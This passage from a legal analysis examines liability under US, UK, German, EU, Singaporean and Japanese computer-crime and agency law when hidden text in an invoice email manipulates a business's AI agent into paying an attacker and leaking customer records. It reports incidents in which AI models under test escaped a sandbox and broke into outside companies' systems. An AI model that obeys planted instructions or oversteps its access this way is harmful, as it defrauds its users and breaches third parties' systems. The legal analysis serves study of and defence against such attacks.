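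This allowed the court to distinguish *Power Ventures* without overruling it. The judges in that case had mostly analyzed authorization and had assumed that Power was the one accessing Facebook. Power's systems had also caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. Perplexity's position was closer to the defendant's in *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), whose browser extension collected data that Meta had already sent to users' computers. A district court found that the extension was not accessing Meta's servers. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that the Assistant does more than passively collect data, but like the extension, the Assistant worked without direct contact between its maker's servers and the platform's.

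The court was also cautious because the CFAA is a criminal statute, even when a company uses it in a civil suit, and under the rule of lenity courts resolve real ambiguity in such statutes against liability. If Perplexity had violated the CFAA, Amazon customers who used the Assistant might be its accomplices. The judges doubted that Congress meant to expose those customers to prosecution for using it to shop. They reached the same result under the California statute, which defines access more broadly but also requires identifying who accessed the computer or caused the access.

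The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." It left open tort claims and whether, on different facts, Perplexity could control the Assistant in a way that meant Perplexity itself entered Amazon's servers. In a footnote, it also preserved Amazon's power to regulate access through its terms of service. The law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court did not address authorization or the $5,000 loss requirement. According to HaystackID, the court also did not address a separate fraud provision of the CFAA, because Amazon had not pressed that claim on appeal.

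Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. It called the Assistant "uniquely reckless" in its petition, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on September 10, MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. The August decision therefore stands, but it addressed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far. The lawsuit continues in the district court.

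### Whose access it is when an attacker chose the act

If the Ninth Circuit's approach applies to the invoice case, the wholesaler accessed the bank's computers with the help of its agent. Even so, the wholesaler probably did not break the hacking law. It is a customer of the bank with a valid login, so under *Van Buren* it should not matter that the access led to a bad payment. The same is true of the wholesaler's mailbox, from which the agent sent out the customer records.

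Suppose instead that the hidden text had told the agent to exploit a flaw in the bank's website and open another customer's account. The wholesaler had no right to enter that account, so the access would be unauthorized and someone must be responsible for it. In Amazon's case, the user gave the order and the user's computer made the connection, so the court did not need to decide which fact mattered more. When an agent is manipulated, the connection still comes from the user's computer, but the order comes from the attacker.

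The decision could also help the attacker, who never communicated directly with the bank's servers either. He sent text to software that ran on someone else's computer. A defence lawyer would argue that Perplexity also did little more than send instructions, and that if this was not access, the attacker's conduct was not access either. That could leave no one legally responsible for the intrusion, because software is not a person and so cannot commit the offence, the user did not mean to commit it, and the attacker would not have accessed the bank's servers.

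The best reply is that Perplexity's instructions carried out what its users had asked for. The attacker's instructions replaced the user's request with his own, which is much closer to the kind of control the court left for another case. A prosecutor can also avoid the issue by using § 2(b), the rule on causing an offence through someone else, which applies even if the defendant did not enter the computer himself. The Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider § 2(b), but its decision makes that rule more important to a case against the attacker, because the argument that he accessed the bank directly is now harder to win, at least in the western states where the court's decisions are binding.

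### Why a deceived user should lack the necessary intent

In the harder case, the wholesaler's main protection is the word "intentionally" in § 1030(a)(2), because the wholesaler did not know that its agent was opening a stranger's account. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that any intent to enter password-protected pages belonged to the user, because the Assistant acted at the user's direction. By the same logic, when an agent acts at an attacker's direction, the intent belongs to the attacker.

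The Justice Department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* policy, a chapter of its manual for prosecutors last updated in May 2022, forbids charges of access without authorization unless the defendant "knew of the facts that made the defendant's access without authorization". Prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew those facts at the time of the conduct, for example with a written warning to the defendant or the defendant's own statements. Under this policy, they could not bring that charge against a wholesaler that learned about the hidden text only after the money had gone.

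The policy also allows a charge of exceeding authorized access only if computer code or configuration divides the system into areas. With a small exception, a contract or workplace policy cannot create that division, so prosecutors would not treat the wholesaler's written instructions to its agent as creating one.

The policy is guidance that, by its own terms, nobody can enforce against the government, and it does not bind a bank or website that sues. But a private plaintiff must also prove a violation of the statute, including intent, so a deceived user should have much the same defence in a civil case. This defence matters because, as Techdirt points out, a platform that cannot sue an agent's maker has a reason to pursue the agent's users. A threatening letter might be effective even if the legal claim is weak.

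The defence is weaker if the platform had already told the user not to access it. The Justice Department treats an express withdrawal of authorization, such as a cease-and-desist letter that the defendant has received and understood, as ending authorization. Suppose the bank had closed the wholesaler's online access and told it so, but a password still worked and the wholesaler left its agent running. Each login would then be knowing and unauthorized, and the attacker's hidden text would not excuse the login itself. A letter that banned only the agent would make the case less clear, because the wholesaler could still log in by hand, and the Department does not charge access without authorization if anyone with the power to grant access had authorized the defendant "under any circumstances".

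### Wu's presumption and the attacker's errand

The Ninth Circuit's focus on which computer contacts the platform may not last, because many agents no longer run on the user's computer. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes a test based instead on whom the agent was acting for. A provider whose agent follows the user's directions would be presumed to share the user's authorization, wherever the software runs. The platform could overcome the presumption by showing that a particular access served the provider's own ends, such as using a customer's login for the provider's own commercial project.

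Wu draws on agency law, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. He also relies on *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018). Rimini, a support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for licensed customers, although Oracle's terms prohibited that method. The Ninth Circuit found no violation of the California hacking statute, because the customers were entitled to the materials. Wu argues that a platform that objects to an AI agent is likewise objecting to the method. A presumption would also give people fair warning, since whether an act is a federal crime would not depend on which machine ran the software.

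The proposal works well for a dispute like Amazon's, where the agent must be acting for either the user or the provider. In the invoice case it acted for neither, and two parts of Wu's argument lead to different results. His exception applies only when the provider pursues its own ends. The provider gained nothing from the theft of $48,000, so it would keep the wholesaler's authorization. But Wu bases the exception on the agency-law principle that delegated authority is limited to the purpose for which someone granted it. The wholesaler wanted its agent to pay genuine bills, and sending 2,000 customer records to a stranger did not serve that purpose. On this principle, the authorization ended when the agent began carrying out the attacker's task.

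Kerr's agency test supports the same conclusion. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) applied the test to Amazon's dispute before the decision. Under it, someone who borrows a password is authorized only while acting for the account holder. Kerr compares the borrower to an employee in an earlier case whose boss gave him a house key so he could feed the pets. The employee later used the key to enter for another reason, and the court found a trespass. A provider whose agent has been manipulated is more like an employee who enters because a stranger forged a note from his boss, and who does not know he has gone beyond what the boss allowed.

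Declaring that the boss had authorized the visit would be the wrong way to protect that employee. If the wholesaler's authorization covered everything its agent did, including what it did for the attacker, the attacker could argue that nobody had accessed anything without authorization, which would weaken the case against him under § 2(b). A better version of Wu's rule would end the authorization once the agent is acting for an outsider, and rely on the intent requirement to protect the provider and the user.

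That version could make Wu's presumption less effective at shifting the burden to the platform and disposing of weak claims, because what a company knew is a question of fact that may need a full exchange of evidence. The platform also sees only the requests that reach it, and cannot tell from those alone whose instructions the agent was following. HaystackID notes that the records that would show this may be spread across the user's computer and the provider's servers. A court could reduce the burden by applying the presumption in favour of the provider and the user but never in favour of the attacker.

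### Agents that run on the provider's servers

Wu gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which uses its own virtual computer rather than the user's browser. If the wholesaler's agent works the same way, the provider's servers contact the bank directly, and the provider cannot rely on the fact that saved Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that such agents carry greater legal risk, and Wilson Sonsini advises developers to avoid connecting their own systems directly to other companies' websites.

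Such a provider resembles Power, whose systems acted directly on Facebook, but that alone would not make it liable for the invoice attack. As long as the bank has not objected to the agent, the provider can rely on the wholesaler's permission to log in. If the bank has told the provider to stop, *Power Ventures* suggests that every later login is unauthorized, including those that pay genuine suppliers. The manipulation would then add to the damage, but the provider would already have broken the law by logging in.

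Manipulation might help the provider on the question of control. The bank would want to show that the provider controlled the agent closely enough to be the one accessing the bank's computers, but a hidden sentence in an email had overridden that control. The bank could answer that the provider supplied and ran the servers, the harness and the standing instructions, and so remained the operator even though a stranger misled the software. It is hard to predict which argument would win. In comments published with McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine exactly what each provider does for its users, and says that the line at which a provider becomes the legally relevant actor is "undefined and currently invisible".

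Moving an agent from the provider's servers to the user's browser may reduce the provider's risk of liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), but it does not make the model less likely to follow planted instructions.

### Break-ins without an outside attacker

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 raised similar questions about intent, although no outsider had steered the models. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of the hacking abilities of several models with some safeguards turned down. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, with one link to the outside. On July 9 they found a flaw in that link, and two days later they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI software company. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during security tests, because a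 misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet.

Lawyers disagree about whether either company could be guilty. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports would make them read like an indictment. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a CFAA charge under the current statute. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes both men and the lawyer Elimu Kajunju, who argues that only the first company this happened to could say it did not know its models might do such a thing.

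Cohen and colleagues see a possible route to liability in § 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization and thereby recklessly causes damage. Giving a capable model a hacking task, switching off its safeguards and leaving it a path to the outside might be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must be intentional. Cohen and colleagues cite *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court accepted, at an early stage, a claim that a carmaker had the necessary intent when its remote software update caused unintended damage. Porsche meant to send its update to the car, however, whereas nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI meant its models to enter Hugging Face.

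The wholesaler is legally safer than either AI company. It gave its agent an ordinary bookkeeping task, and the agent stayed within the accounts it had credentials for. Kajunju's argument could become relevant if the wholesaler left its settings unchanged after the first attack and suffered a second. Even then, the wholesaler would know only that its agent could be misled, not the facts that made a particular access unauthorized.

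Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data". An outsider who turns the wholesaler's agent against it fits that description better than the wholesaler does. The order cannot change what prosecutors must prove.

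### The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act

Congress could make it easier to hold an agent's user or maker responsible. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would create liability for the operators and developers of AI agents. Whether such a law covers a manipulated agent depends largely on the state of mind it requires. If the operator must have intended or known of the unlawful act, the wholesaler would be about as safe as it is under the CFAA.

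A recklessness standard that applied to the access itself would cover more cases. Providers can hardly deny knowing about prompt injection, so a court would have to decide whether taking that risk was unreasonable given the particular agent and its permissions. Letting an agent change a supplier's bank details and send $48,000 without approval would be harder to defend than letting it only draft the payment for a human to approve.

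## How hacking and computer-fraud laws outside the United States treat the same act

In the United States, the hacking case against the invoice attacker depends largely on whether he "accessed" a computer he never logged in to. Legislatures elsewhere have worded their offences differently, and under several of them the question is easier to answer or does not arise on the same facts.

### United Kingdom

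#### Access without entry

Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform any function, intending to secure access to a program or data held in any computer and knowing that this access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance *Computer Misuse Act*, the computer that performs the function can be the defendant's own. The invoice attacker therefore completed the physical part of the offence when he sent his email, and would have done so even if the agent had ignored it.

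*Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (Wilson, 2019) explains that this offence was justified by treating hacking as a kind of digital trespass, but its wording covers more than trespass. Under section 17(2), a person secures access to data if, by causing a computer to perform a function, he alters, erases, copies, moves or uses the data, or has it output. Changing the supplier's bank details counts as altering data, and emailing the customer records counts as having data output. A prosecutor would have to prove that the attacker caused these things through the agent, but not that he entered the wholesaler's system.

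The test for authorization also helps the prosecutor. Under section 17(5), access is unauthorised if the person is not entitled to control that access and has no consent "to access by him" from someone who is. The wholesaler consented to access by its own agent, but not by the attacker. The agent's valid credentials, which cause difficulty in American law, therefore matter little here.

The attacker's best precedent is *DPP v Bignell* (1998). Two police officers asked a computer operator for information from the police national computer. The operator did not know that they wanted it for themselves. The court held that the officers had not committed the section 1 offence. The House of Lords later explained the result by saying that the officers might merely have asked someone else to use the computer, and that the operator had stayed within his authority. A defence lawyer could describe the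 invoice attack similarly, as a request to an agent that was allowed to open the database.

But *Bignell* is a weak defence for the attacker, although a court would have to distinguish it. The operator in that case had authority to respond to requests "made to him in proper form by police officers", as the CPS quotes the Lords, while the wholesaler never told its agent to answer requests from strangers for customer records. The Bignells also persuaded a person, whereas the attacker made a computer perform a function, which is what section 1 covers.

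The Lords' explanation comes from *Ex parte Allison*, decided in August 1999, which also narrowed *Bignell*. A credit analyst at American Express in Florida was authorized to work on certain customers' accounts, but her login also opened others. She passed information from those other accounts to accomplices who forged credit cards. SCL's *RE Allison; v Bow Street Magistrates’ Court, Ex Parte Allison* (1999) reports that the Lords held that authority must cover the actual data involved, not just data "of the same kind". A person may therefore lack authority over data that their login can open. The CPS adds that an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of the employee's authority. A written rule can be such a limit, whereas the US Supreme Court left open whether a rule without a technical barrier counts.

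*Allison* does not make the wholesaler guilty, even though its agent went beyond its task, because the wholesaler controls access to its own database and cannot access it without its own consent. The case is harder if hidden text makes the agent open another customer's account at the bank, because that access would be unauthorised. Even then, the wholesaler would be guilty only if it knew at the time that the access was unauthorised, and recklessness is not enough.

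#### What a mailbox owner agrees to receive

Section 3 makes it an offence to do an unauthorised act, knowing it is unauthorised, with intent to impair a computer's operation or the reliability of its data, or recklessness about impairing them. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3(5) extends the offence to a person who causes such an act, so the section expressly covers acts done through others, for which American prosecutors have to use a general rule. The attacker caused the agent to put a false account number in the supplier's record, which made the wholesaler's data unreliable.

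A sender might argue that anyone with an open mailbox agrees to receive email. The leading authority on that consent is the High Court's *Director of Public Prosecutions v Lennon* (2006). David Lennon, a teenager whose employer had fired him, used a "mail-bombing" program to flood the company with messages, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. A youth court judge dismissed the charge because the company's servers existed to receive email. The High Court reversed that decision. Mr Justice Jack accepted that a computer owner normally consents to receiving email. He compared the owner to a householder, who consents to visitors walking up to the door but not to a burglar on the path or a letter box choked with rubbish.

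He suggested testing whether Lennon knew he had no consent by asking what the company would have answered if Lennon had asked first. The invoice attacker would do badly on this test, because no business would agree to receive an instruction, invisible to its staff, to replace a supplier's bank details. The judge also said that implied consent does not cover emails sent to interrupt the proper use of a system rather than to communicate with its owner. It is hard to describe text as communication with the owner when the sender has hidden it from them.

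Lord Justice Keene, the other judge, was more cautious, distinguishing bulk email that overwhelms a server from merely unwanted messages that do not "overwhelm or otherwise harm the server". A single invoice would not overwhelm a server, so the attacker would rely on this passage, while the prosecutor would argue that corrupting a record is another kind of harm. The court applied an older version of section 3, which punished unauthorised modification of a computer's contents, but the test of consent has barely changed.

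The prosecutor can also rely on the email's false sender. In *Zezev* (2002), which the High Court later followed, the judges held that a bogus email makes a computer's data unreliable if it causes the computer to record the wrong sender. Mr Justice Jack thought the company had not consented to malicious emails in its manager's name, though he left open whether a joke email would be different. On this reasoning, the attacker may have committed the section 3 offence as soon as his forged invoice reached the mailbox, before the agent read it. This argument is not available against an attacker who writes under his own name or plants text on his own website.

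#### Fraud on a machine

The Fraud Act 2006 best covers the $48,000. English deception offences used to require that a human mind be deceived, so they did not cover lies told to a machine. Section 2 of the 2006 Act instead punishes anyone who dishonestly makes a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause a loss or a risk of loss. Under section 2(5), a person can make a representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive, convey or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". An AI agent that reads invoices is such a system. The offence is complete even if nobody believes the lie and no money moves. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison.

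The CPS tells prosecutors that they may charge a related offence such as fraud where it is likely to bring a higher sentence, and it gives phishing as an example of conduct that the Fraud Act covers. But the Act may not cover a bare order to transfer money, such as the one in the Bankr incident, because the order may contain no false statement. Wire fraud law in the United States has the same limit. The Act also defines gain and loss in terms of money and other property, and English courts have not treated confidential information as property. For the customer records, a prosecutor would therefore use section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act, or section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which punishes obtaining personal data without the consent of the organisation that controls it. In the invoice case that organisation is the wholesaler, so section 170 does not expose it to liability.

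#### Reform in 2026

In May 2026 the UK government announced that it would update the Computer Misuse Act. The Record's *UK moves to shield security researchers in cybercrime law overhaul* reported that no draft was available and that it was unclear whether security researchers would get a statutory defence. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the briefing as promising to "unlock the power of cyber security professionals". A defence would matter to people who test agents. A researcher who plants harmless instructions on a public page to see whose agents disclose data is hard to distinguish from an attacker under section 1 unless the agents' users have agreed to the test.

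The announcement also included Cyber Crime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what suspects may do before there is enough evidence to prosecute. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Paul Foster, head of the National Crime Agency's cybercrime unit, said the orders are due in late 2027 or early 2028. Foster was discussing the case of two men who each received five and a half years for an attack on Transport for London that caused an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. It was only the second case to produce convictions under section 3ZA, which covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage to, for example, transport, the supply of money or national security. The section also applies to causing such an act. A single diverted payment is far below its threshold, but planted text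 that made a transport operator's agent shut down the operator's systems might meet it.

Other work concerns preparation more than criminal liability. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced in October that officials were studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Such incidents could unfold faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

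### The Budapest Convention and EU directives

Much of the world's computer-crime law follows the Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty that countries outside Europe can also join. Members must create the offences it describes in their own law, because the treaty does not itself make anyone guilty. Its influence is still growing. Malaysia is replacing its 1997 computer-crimes statute partly to meet the Convention's requirements, according to *Malaysian parliament passes Bill to prosecute complex cyber threats better* (Sallehuddin and Rahim, 2026).

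Article 2 of the Convention requires parties to make it an offence to intentionally access a computer system "without right". The Convention's official explanatory report defines access as entering all or part of a system, and excludes merely sending an email or a file to it. The invoice attacker is therefore guilty of illegal access only if a national court treats the agent's entry as his, which is roughly the position under American law.

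Articles 4 and 8 fit the case better. Article 4 covers altering or deleting data without right, which describes the change to the supplier's bank details. Article 8, on computer-related fraud, covers causing someone a loss of property, with dishonest intent to gain, through any "input, alteration, deletion or suppression of computer data" or through interference with a system's functioning. The attacker entered text that caused the payment, and he gained the money. According to the explanatory report, Article 8 is meant to cover any undue manipulation of data processing intended to transfer property illegally.

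EU law has a similar division. Directive 2013/40/EU requires member states to punish illegal access, but only where the offender infringes a security measure. It separately requires them to criminalise altering or deleting data. A later directive, 2019/713, covers payment fraud. Its Article 6 applies to anyone who, to make an unlawful gain, performs or causes a transfer of money by introducing or altering computer data without right. The word "causes" helps the article cover an attacker who manipulates an agent into giving the payment order.

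The recitals of the 2013 directive, the explanatory passages before its articles, state that it imposes no criminal liability on people who act without criminal intent, such as someone who does not know that access was unauthorised. They add that breaking a website's terms of service should not by itself lead to prosecution for illegal access.

### Germany

Three provisions of German law could apply to the invoice attack, each to a different part of it. The German law firm Heuking (2026) warns that planted text can make an agent disclose confidential information or perform specific actions. Under the Criminal Code, whether the attacker has committed an offence may depend on which of these the agent does.

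Disclosure is the difficult case under Section 202a, which punishes a person with up to three years in prison for obtaining access to data that is not intended for him and is specially protected against unauthorised access, if he does so by overcoming the protection. The wholesaler's customer records were protected by a login, but the login worked as designed when it admitted an agent with the right credentials. A prosecutor would argue that the attacker overcame the protection because it no longer kept him out. The defence would answer that he bypassed it by manipulating an agent that already had access, and that the German constitution forbids courts to extend a criminal provision by analogy.

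The defence probably has the stronger argument. In 2010, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that criminals who copied unencrypted data from the magnetic strips of bank cards had not violated section 202a, because nothing on the strips protected the data from being read. The invoice case is less clear because there was a real barrier, but the attacker did nothing to it.

Section 263a fits the payment very well. Parliament added it in 1986 because ordinary fraud, in section 263, requires a deceived human being. It punishes a person who, intending an unlawful gain, damages another's property by influencing the result of a data processing operation. He can do so in four ways:

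- by setting up a program incorrectly;
- by using incorrect or incomplete data;
- by using data without authorization;
- by any other unauthorised influence on the course of the processing.

The attacker's account number was incorrect data because he presented it as the supplier's. His hidden instruction is harder to call incorrect, since an instruction is neither true nor false, but it can fall under the last item. The agent's output was the payment order, which directly caused the loss. The maximum prison sentence in ordinary cases is five years.

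However, the Federal Court of Justice reads the third item narrowly, asking whether the same conduct towards a human being would have been a deception. If courts applied that test to every kind of influence, a false invoice would still easily meet it, but a bare command to transfer tokens would be more doubtful, for the same reason as in England.

Germany's two fraud sections together avoid the American difficulty of separating a manipulated agent from a deceived employee. If the agent makes the payment itself, the charge is computer fraud under section 263a. If it only prepares the payment and a bookkeeper is deceived into approving it, the charge is ordinary fraud under section 263. Both offences carry the same maximum sentence, so it matters little how closely the agent's decision resembles a human one.

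Section 303a covers the supplier's record. It punishes unlawfully deleting, suppressing or altering data with up to two years in prison, and would also apply if planted text made an agent delete files. It should matter little that the attacker did not type the change himself, because someone who uses a machine to do damage is responsible for what he makes it do. No German court appears to have applied any of these provisions to prompt injection.

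The deceived wholesaler commits none of the three offences in the invoice case, because they all require intent and section 263a also requires an aim to gain unlawfully. However, intent in German law is broader than knowledge in English law. It includes recognising a real possibility and accepting it, though carelessness alone is not enough. If an agent had already damaged another company's data several times, and its deployer accepted the risk of more damage and left it running, a prosecutor could at least argue that the deployer had intent under section 303a.

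### Singapore and Japan

Singapore's Computer Misuse Act 1993 borrows much of its language from the British statute, but its section 4 offence applies whether or not the access is authorised. The section punishes anyone who causes a computer to perform a function for the purpose of securing access to a program or data, with intent to commit an offence that involves property, fraud, dishonesty or bodily harm and carries at least two years in prison. The maximum penalty under section 4 is ten years in prison, a fine of S$50,000, or both.

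This removes the main point of dispute in the invoice case. Even if the agent had every right to open the database and the bank account, the attacker still caused a computer to secure access to data, and did so in order to defraud. The section does not cover the wholesaler, which intended no offence. But the section is broad, because almost any fraudster uses a computer at some stage. A provision that ignores authorization comes close to punishing fraud a second time because it involved a computer.

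Japan comes closest to what Khanna proposed for the United States, an offence that depends on what the system's user wanted. Its 1999 unauthorized-access statute is narrow. It covers people who, over a network, enter someone else's password or other identification code, or enter data that gets round an access control. The invoice attacker did neither in any obvious sense. But Article 168-2 of the Penal Code, added in 2011 to deal with computer viruses, covers records that give a computer improper commands, so that it fails to act as its user intends or acts against the user's intention. It is an offence to create such a record for use on another person's computer without good reason, or to put it into use there, with a maximum sentence of three years.

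Apart from the word "commands", this could be a definition of indirect prompt injection. A court would have to accept that an ordinary sentence can command a computer. Japanese law would also require the command to be improper. The Supreme Court applied that limit in 2022 when it acquitted a website operator whose script used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency without telling them. The court agreed that the script ran against the visitors' intentions, but acquitted him because its effect on their computers was small and it was not socially unacceptable. That reasoning would not protect someone who stole $48,000, but it would probably protect a website owner who hides a line asking AI agents not to copy his articles.

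### Entry and manipulation compared

The table applies the national offences to the invoice case as it stands, with a user that did not know about the hidden text.

| Statute | Conduct required | Attacker caught? | Deceived user exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act, s 1 | Causing a computer to perform a function to secure access, knowing it is unauthorised | Probably, including for the records | No |
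| UK Computer Misuse Act, s 3 | Unauthorised act that impairs data or a computer, or causing one | Probably, for the bank details | No |
| UK Fraud Act, s 2 | False representation to a person or system, for gain or loss | Yes, for the money | No |
| German Criminal Code, § 202a | Overcoming protection to reach data | Doubtful | No |
| German Criminal Code, § 263a | Influencing data processing for unlawful gain | Yes, for the money | No |
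| German Criminal Code, § 303a | Unlawfully altering or deleting data | Probably, for the bank details | No |
| Singapore Computer Misuse Act, s 4 | Securing access, authorised or not, in order to commit an offence such as fraud | Probably | No |
| Japanese Penal Code, art 168-2 | Commands that make a computer act against its user's intention | Probably, if a sentence is a command | No |

Laws against manipulating data processing fit this attack better than laws against unauthorized entry, at least for the money and the altered record. The attacker's wrong was the input he gave the wholesaler's system and what he meant that input to do, which a court can examine directly under section 263a. Under section 202a, the court has to look for a broken barrier, and the attack succeeded because the attacker didn't need to break one.

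Computer fraud and data interference offences are much less useful for the customer records. Computer fraud requires a loss of property, and data interference requires altered or missing data, but the wholesaler still has its records and has lost only their secrecy. Legislatures mostly protect secrecy through the access offences. In Germany, an attacker who uses planted text only to obtain confidential files may therefore escape the provisions under which he would be convicted if he took money. This is a serious gap, because a manipulated agent can leak files as easily as it can pay invoices.

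Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 nominally concerns access, but it closes most of that gap because Parliament defined access by its effects, such as copying or output, and made authorisation depend on whether the defendant himself had consent. A country that wanted to cover text planted to manipulate an AI agent could copy those definitions without writing a new offence for AI.

Manipulation offences can also be too broad. A job applicant who hides a line in a CV to raise his score is influencing data processing, and in a sense every business that adjusts its website to rank higher in search results is too. Germany's section 263a avoids most such cases by requiring damage to property and an unlawful gain, while Japan relies on a judge's view of what is improper. The German limits are easier to predict, which matters in criminal law, but they also prevent section 263a from covering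 the stolen records.

None of this requires treating the deceived user more harshly. The last column of the table is the same in every row because each offence requires knowledge or intent that the wholesaler did not have.

### When attacker, server and victim are in different countries

An English wholesaler may keep its supplier database on servers in Ireland and use an agent that runs in the United States, while the attacker writes from a fourth country. Under sections 4 and 5 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, English courts can try a section 1 offence if the accused acted in England and Wales or sought data held on a computer there. For a section 3 offence, either the accused or the target computer must have been there. The courts can also try a British national who acted abroad if the act was a crime where he did it.

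If the attacker is abroad and the database is in Dublin, these rules could prevent an English hacking charge even though the victim is English, unless the attack also targeted a computer in England, such as the one holding the mailbox. The CPS reads the rules more broadly and suggests that activity passing through a server in the country may be enough. A fraud charge avoids the problem because, under the Criminal Justice Act 1993, English courts can try a fraud if the resulting loss occurred in England and Wales, wherever the computers were. German law is similar because section 9 of the Criminal Code treats an offence as committed both where the offender acted and where its result occurred, and the result of computer fraud is a financial loss.

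Several countries may therefore be able to prosecute the same email, and the Budapest Convention calls for them to consult each other where appropriate, but one of them still has to find the attacker and bring him to court. Under the Convention, extradition generally requires that the conduct be punishable in both countries by at least a year in prison. In *Allison*, the Lords had to interpret the British Act to decide whether an American extradition request could go ahead. If the country holding the invoice attacker treats access as illegal only when a security measure is broken, a request based on hacking may fail there, while one based on the false invoice and the $48,000 has a much better chance.

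## When a business is bound by, or liable for, what its manipulated agent did

Even if no prosecutor charges the wholesaler, other people may claim that it is bound by, or liable for, what its agent did. The attacker could claim that the wholesaler's system approved his invoice. An honest firm could have shipped goods because of an email the agent sent, and the 2,000 customers whose data leaked could want compensation. These claims depend on when a business must answer for acts it did not perform itself, which is mainly a question of agency law.

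### How one person's acts bind another

American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the case law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under § 1.01, as printed in *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), agency arises when a principal and another person agree that the person will act on the principal's behalf and under its control. The third party is whoever the human agent deals with.

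A human agent has actual authority under § 2.01 when she reasonably believes, based on the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants her to act as she does. For example, a bookkeeper has actual authority to pay the monthly bills if her employer tells her to pay them. Apparent authority exists under § 2.03 when a third party reasonably believes that someone may act for the principal, and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), actual authority depends on the human agent's reasonable belief, and apparent authority on the third party's.

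Apparent authority can therefore bind a principal to an act it had forbidden. If the wholesaler privately tells its bookkeeper to stop ordering stationery, but the stationer has filled her orders for years and hears nothing of the change, the wholesaler must pay for the next order. Riedl and Desai (2025) explain in *AI Agents and the Law* that this rule moves the risk of a misbehaving human agent from the third party to the principal, which is expected to manage the impression it gives.

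Two further rules can make a principal responsible for an act that nobody had authority to perform. Under § 2.05, on estoppel, a business that carelessly lets others believe someone is acting for it may have to compensate a person who justifiably relied on that belief and suffered a loss as a result. Ratification, covered by § 4.01, is a principal's later approval of an unauthorized act. DeMott's *Ratification* describes it as the principal's one-sided agreement to be bound by the act as if actual authority had existed from the start. A business can ratify by its conduct, for example by knowingly keeping the benefit of an unauthorized deal.

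Separate rules cover torts, which are civil wrongs such as negligence. Under § 7.07, an employer is liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of her employment, even if the employer did nothing wrong. An employee acts outside that scope when she pursues an independent course of conduct that she does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Lawyers call this a "frolic", after *Joel v Morison*, an 1834 English case about a servant who might have driven his master's cart on an errand of his own.

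### Why these rules reach software only by analogy

According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals trying to escape liability usually argue either that no agency relationship existed or that the agent exceeded its authority. The wholesaler could easily win the first argument, because software cannot consent and, under the comments to § 1.04 of the Restatement, a mere instrument cannot be a principal or an agent. Agency rules apply directly to the wholesaler, the provider and their staff, but not to the software.

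Winning that argument would not help the wholesaler much. If the software is only an instrument, like a fax machine, its actions look like the wholesaler's own, and the wholesaler can't claim that the software exceeded its authority. The wholesaler would do better to argue that courts should treat the software like a human agent, whose authority has limits.

That analogy is hard to apply because actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, and the frolic exception depends on the agent's intention. A court would need a substitute for both. For belief, it could ask what a reasonable human assistant would have understood from the wholesaler's instructions. That understanding must come from the wholesaler's own words or conduct, so the attacker's hidden text would not count. On this approach, the AI agent had no actual authority to send a stranger 2,000 customer records.

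The payment is a closer case. The wholesaler owed this supplier $48,000 and had put the agent in charge of paying its invoices. A human bookkeeper who received a perfect forgery might reasonably have believed that her employer wanted her to pay it, and under § 2.01 that belief could be enough to give her actual authority. But that authority would not entitle the forger to the money.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) predicts that courts will instinctively turn to agency law. It also warns that the usual tools for interpreting contracts, such as intent and reasonable expectations, depend on a human principal with a state of mind to examine. None of the wholesaler's staff had read the attacker's email, so the wholesaler had no state of mind about it.

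### Permission against purpose

A court could attribute the agent's acts to the wholesaler on either of two readings. On the first, the permission reading, a user is responsible for every output that its settings allow. The wholesaler chose those settings, benefits from the agent's speed, and could have lowered the $50,000 limit. This reading is easy to apply because a court only has to establish that the output came from the wholesaler's system. It also stops a business from keeping its agent's good bargains and blaming manipulation for the bad ones.

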